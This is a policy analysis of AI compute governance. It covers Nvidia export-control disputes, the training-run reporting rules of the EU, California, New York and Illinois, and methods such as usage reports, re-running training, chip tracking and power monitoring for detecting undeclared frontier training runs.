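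The White House's support for Nvidia may also make officials feel less free to investigate the company. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang disclosed that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A BIS investigator who heard about the calls might well hesitate to open a case against Nvidia, though none of this is evidence that anyone interfered with one.

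A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its CEO, Jensen Huang. But Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation is not a finding, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described the hearing as the beginning of a "quest for facts".

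Another dispute concerns sales that the government approved. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia sold at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military after the Commerce Department approved the sales. If so, better reporting would have made little difference, because the department already knew about the sales and allowed them. This dispute is about licensing policy and how close the buyers' military links were.

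Congress is now looking into the handling of the Megaspeed case. House Democrats have asked for records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. The case files would be the most useful records, because they should show when investigators opened each case, when they last worked on it and who, if anyone, told them to stop.

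## Could usage reports reveal an undeclared frontier training run?

The Megaspeed investigation is about where chips went. A regulator needs usage reports to find an undeclared training run, but the laws passed so far require little information about training.

### Which laws require notice of a training run?

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to European Commission guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission should therefore hear about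 some runs before they finish.

But the act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that trains a model only for its own use may never have to notify anyone. The threshold is also slightly imprecise, because the Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that is accurate to within 30% (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, so a small excess doesn't prove that the developer lied.

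California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, but it doesn't require notice that a run is planned or under way. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary might mention a model unknown to the state, though a company that wanted to hide the model would presumably leave it out.

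New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to list its training runs. But the state office in charge can ask for more information, so New York could probably add a question about planned runs without passing a new law.

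Illinois has a very similar law that takes effect on the same day. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that from 2028 the law will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor must check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, and might never ask for a complete list of training runs.

These gaps are partly deliberate, since the state laws are mainly meant to make safety practices public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But these laws will give regulators little help in finding hidden training runs.

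The United States used to have a more direct requirement. From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the order and a proposed BIS rule also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

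Congress had not replaced the order with a statute by July 2026, but federal oversight has since grown in other ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as requiring approval before an advanced model's release. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit the "inputs" to frontier development. If CAISI used that power to cap computing, it would need to measure how much each company had used.

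### How many chips does a large run need?

The size of a training run is

FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, and with the H100's 989 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) needs

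10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 H100s.

That comes to about 70 million chip-hours. A developer can use more chips for less time, but the total stays the same unless utilisation changes.

The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, about 760 H100s, is instead meant to control remote access by companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The table shows how long that many H100s, and other numbers of them, would take to reach three thresholds.

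| H100s | Where the number comes from | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Registration limit in a 2025 treaty proposal | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 760 | BIS remote access threshold | 38 days | 1.1 years | 10.5 years |
| 32,500 | 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 22 hours | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 | Cluster threshold in the revoked US order | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

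Nobody would spend ten years on one run, because chips and software improve so quickly that a developer who started later would finish sooner with a better model. The distributed training analysis uses a formula from Epoch AI to estimate that, at the current pace of improvement, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting. A customer that stays below the BIS threshold therefore can't train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a useful amount of time, although it could exceed the EU's threshold in about a year.

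The old cluster threshold was too high to catch every 10²⁶-operation training run by itself. A developer with 90,000 H100s would have been below it and could still have completed such a run in about a month. The order also required developers to report the run itself, which was supposed to cover such cases.

All these figures depend on the hardware and the type of arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train in 8 bits needs only about 16,000 H100s for the 90-day run. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks are more than twice as fast as H100s, so 14,300 of them would be enough even in 16 bits. A regulator who converts chip counts into FLOP should assume the developer is skilled, or the calculated ceiling will be too low.

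### Customer names and chip-hours

Usage reports can contain anything from the customer's name to a full record of the training. More detailed reports are harder to fake because more details have to be consistent.

| Report | What a false report has to match | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Contract, payments, company registration | Bank records, hidden owners, login records |
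| Chip-hours billed | Invoices, the customer's accounts, number of chips on site | Power meter, bank transfers |
| Workload log | Total chip-hours, plus the power use and network traffic expected from the declared work | Power use over time, traffic between servers, sales to users |
| Training record | The result of repeating any part of the training | The inspector's own re-run |

A customer's name suggests who might be training a model, but not whether they are. The BIS rule gives data centres a strong reason to collect names, but a Chinese developer could get around it by renting through a Singapore front company, which needs only a registration, a contract and a bank account. Investigators could trace the payments or check where users log in from, though users can disguise their location fairly easily. Customer names don't help if the developer owns the data centre.

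Chip-hours are more informative because they limit how large a training run could have been. A customer that rented H100s for 1 million chip-hours can't have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model, even at full 8-bit speed, but one that rented them for 80 million could have, and the regulator should ask what it used them for. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so reporting them would take little extra work.

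An operator that wants to help a customer hide a run can understate the hours and claim that the chips were idle. The customer's accounts won't expose this if the customer is colluding. Electricity use is a better check. At the rated power of Nvidia's H100 servers, 70 million chip-hours take about 90 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. An operator that reported only half the hours would have to explain what used the other 45 gigawatt-hours. The check fails if the operator generates its own electricity and reads its own meter.

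The penalties for leaving something out are small compared with the cost of a training run. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 70 million hours cost $140 million. According to DLA Piper, the maximum fine for a first violation of the California, New York or Illinois law is $1 million, less than 1% of that. A developer might worry more about losing customers or losing the approval it needs to release its next model.

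### Why is training hard to recognise?

A workload log is supposed to separate training from inference, which is the use of a finished model. The two often look different from outside. In training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model, and exchange those adjustments, called gradients, before starting the next batch. This moves large amounts of data between servers, and power use tends to stay high day and night, with short dips during the exchanges. In inference, each group of chips can serve its own users without exchanging data with other groups, and demand usually falls when those users are asleep.

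But a lot of inference doesn't serve users. A developer may have a model write millions of practice problems for its successor, or run thousands of AI agents on its own research. This work can keep the chips busy all night, and it produces no sales that an inspector could compare with the log.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation.

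Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original training and 7 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 80% of the reinforcement learning compute goes to generating attempts. If the log labels that 80% as inference, the jobs labelled "training" add up to only 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold in California and New York, where reinforcement learning counts toward the total. The regulator would get about half the true figure, even though every label could be technically correct. A better log would also record whether the developer used each job's output for further training.

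A dishonest developer can also alter the patterns that inspectors look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying work by outside measurements, such as power use, is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. It might be feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code, because they could then measure jobs whose purpose they knew and compare later readings with those measurements.

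Restricting what chips can do may be more reliable than trying to identify their workloads. One option in the same survey is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips, for example 128. The text that a model sends to users takes up very little space, whereas the gradients of a model with 160 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 320 gigabytes. Sending them once over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about seven hours. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, but the limit would need to be very low because newer training methods exchange much less data.

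Another option is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip communicates with. The survey estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such processors are in use, the accuracy of a workload log will depend mostly on the honesty of the company that writes it.

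### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors could avoid the classification problem by checking the computation itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed this in 2023, and later verification work has built on his idea. During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data and settings used between copies. An inspector later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the earlier copy and compares the result with the later one. The developer can also file a short digital fingerprint of each copy during the run, which reveals nothing about the model but makes the record hard to rewrite afterwards.

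The sampling rule for chips works here too. If a record has 1,000 intervals and 5% of them are false, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, those checks take about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would keep about 1,900 H100s busy for 90 days. That is a lot of compute for a regulator, but only about 6% of what the run used. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow small discrepancies and set a limit on them.

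A record is hard to fake because a verifier might re-run almost any part of it. To pass off a secret run as a harmless project, a developer would have to do nearly all of the harmless project's computing too, leaving few chip-hours for the secret run.

Even after verifying a declared run, inspectors need to account for the rest of the chips' time to rule out another run. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s, which supply 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and inspectors verify jobs that took 100 million. At 40% utilisation, the other 8 million could have supplied about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too little for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the site but enough for one of 10²⁵. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to account for at least another million chip-hours, and more if the developer could have trained in 8 bits. They also have to time the re-runs, because a developer could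 claim that a job took ten hours when it took six.

The biggest practical obstacle is finding somewhere to do the re-runs. The inspector needs the developer's secret data and model, and computers that the developer can't tamper with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for a data centre that all parties trust, which it describes as "a tall order". Agreeing on one should be easier within a single country, where a company already has to trust its own government with some secrets, than between the United States and China.

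People inside the company might need much less technology to notice a hidden run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests placing full-time auditors at high-risk AI developers. An auditor who sees the job schedule every day and talks informally with the engineers may learn more than one who reads a quarterly log. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

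Scher also suggests testing models for unexplained gains in capability. If a new model is much better than its declared training can explain, the developer may have used more computing than it reported. But better algorithms can produce the same gains. The distributed training analysis cites an estimate that they reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold every year. A model that performs as if it had three times the declared computing may just use algorithms that are a year newer, so this test would reveal only very large hidden runs.

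### Splitting the work among customers

If a law requires cloud companies to report only large customers, a developer can pose as many small ones. Suppose the companies must report anyone who rents more than 1,000 H100s. A developer that needs 32,500 could set up 40 front companies, each renting just over 800, and the cloud companies would have nothing to report. Pharmacies avoided the limits of individual drug wholesalers in much the same way.

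A cloud company could notice that 40 new customers started on the same day, paid from related bank accounts and sent one another large amounts of data. If the 40 were split evenly among ten cloud companies, each company would see only four. The regulator therefore also needs records of customers below the reporting threshold, or at least pooled information from the companies about who pays for them.

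The BIS rule deals with part of this problem. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing that a data centre provides to companies from the restricted countries, so dividing an order among several Chinese subsidiaries shouldn't help. It also combines "linked data centres", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether BIS would combine unrelated data centres when a customer links the servers it rents in them over the internet. BIS could settle this in the final rule.

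Developers can also divide a run between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another, secretly under the same control, continues the training with 2 × 10²⁴. Together they pass 10²⁵, but neither does alone. Mayer Brown explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model is expected to take on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original computing. The second company used less than a quarter, so it would fall below that cutoff. A regulator could easily miss the total unless it had both companies' usage reports and knew they were under the same control.

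### Can a developer train a frontier model in many small sites?

The most serious challenge to thresholds is distributed training, in which chips in many places work on one model over ordinary internet connections. Developers normally put all their chips in one building because the chips must exchange so much data during training. Researchers have found ways for each site to work alone for longer and send less data each time it communicates.

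*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a simulation to estimate what a determined developer could do under very strict rules. Each site is limited to the computing power of 16 H100s, the threshold above which a 2025 treaty proposal would require registration. The developer has a slow connection but can train for about two years, since the paper assumes such a treaty would slow AI progress enough to make long runs worthwhile.

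| Threshold to exceed | Small sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the treaty proposal's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The cost of a dispersed run rises much faster than its size because a large number of sites can't coordinate efficiently. By the formula above, about 2,000 H100s in one building could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in two years with 8-bit arithmetic. The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000, so hiding the run in small sites takes almost 40 times as much hardware. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, dispersal only about triples the cost.

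The simulation also implies that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. A strict limit on unregistered sites would thus be a real barrier to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a weak one to a run of 10²⁵. The company would have broken the law in either case, because the thresholds are based on the number of operations, not the model's quality.

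These estimates are extrapolations from smaller training runs. The largest published run with the main method used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a 20th of the EU threshold and a 200th of California's. Much of the simulation is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel. It also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that every site finishes its share on time. On the other hand, the estimates generally assume that the methods will perform worse at larger scales than they have so far, and several large labs are working on better methods. The analysis is most persuasive for 10²⁵ FLOP, where it extrapolates less.

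Its recommended countermeasures rely mostly on chips and people. Monitoring internet traffic would probably achieve little, because most traffic is encrypted and the volume from each site could be ordinary. Capping everyone's connection speed would heavily burden the public. A chip registry with location verification looks much better, because a dispersed run needs more chips than a concentrated one and the authorities would notice if many chips stopped reporting. However, older chips without the necessary firmware would remain a gap for years.

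The analysis also recommends registering clusters by total memory as well as speed, because chips with a lot of memory make small sites more useful. It estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

More sites also need more staff, any of whom might report the scheme. If each site has one employee with a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is about 99% with 4,706 sites (1 − 0.999⁴⁷⁰⁶) but only 3% with 34. Whistleblowers are therefore another defence that works much better at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁵. California already protects employees of frontier developers who report violations of its law, and Illinois will too, but New York's act has no such protection. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which includes a reward programme, and the analysis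 proposes a similar one for people who report unauthorised training.

An inspector who finds one site may find records that lead to the others. But some training methods allow a run to continue after losing a site, so the authorities would need to inspect all the suspected sites at about the same time.

### Runs on chips that no inventory lists

The methods described so far work best when the regulator knows where the chips are, because it can then demand logs, read the meters and send someone to repeat the training. If the chips are missing from every inventory, nobody reports their use, and the regulator has to look for physical signs.

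Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a large training run. At the rated power of Nvidia's servers, 32,500 H100s draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, all of which the cooling equipment must release as heat. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 90 days would need ten times as much power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that data centres of frontier scale are too large to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. Neither method would detect a site with 16 H100s, which draws about 20 kilowatts, as much as a small row of houses.

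*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is less confident about finding secret data centres, even though it also considers satellites and other intelligence. It favours tracking the chips, because only a few companies make them and because distributed training lets many sites train one model together. The two views are compatible if finding a building is easier than learning what it is for. Satellite photographs can show a new substation and rooftop cooling equipment, and thermal images can show that a building is warm, but neither can show whether the machines inside are AI chips or whether they are training a model. A government could also hide the site by building it underground or next to a steelworks that uses far more power.

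Intelligence agencies can look for other traces, such as payments for chip rentals, unusual hiring and messages between known researchers. Scher warns that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He cites an estimate that fewer than eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is far easier to find because it uses about 100,000 times as much computing as those innovations took. As AI does more of the research, though, a secret project may need fewer people, leaving fewer potential informants.

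Missing chips may be the best sign of an undeclared run. If a material balance shows that 32,500 H100s have disappeared, someone could be using them for a large run. Epoch AI's median estimate of the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for about 20 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. But those chips went to many buyers, and the total doesn't show what any of them did with the chips. The US and EU thresholds also don't require a Chinese developer to declare a run it keeps in China, so finding one would be a success for intelligence rather than reporting.

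A smaller gap could matter too. In a balance as large as Megaspeed's, 2,000 chips could go missing unnoticed. If they were H100s in one building, training at 8-bit precision, they could complete about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four and a half months, nearly twice the EU threshold. They would draw about 2.5 megawatts, which is ordinary for an industrial site.

Even a good lead is of limited use if inspectors can't enter the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher suggests a similar power for AI, but points out that no country has ever used the convention's.
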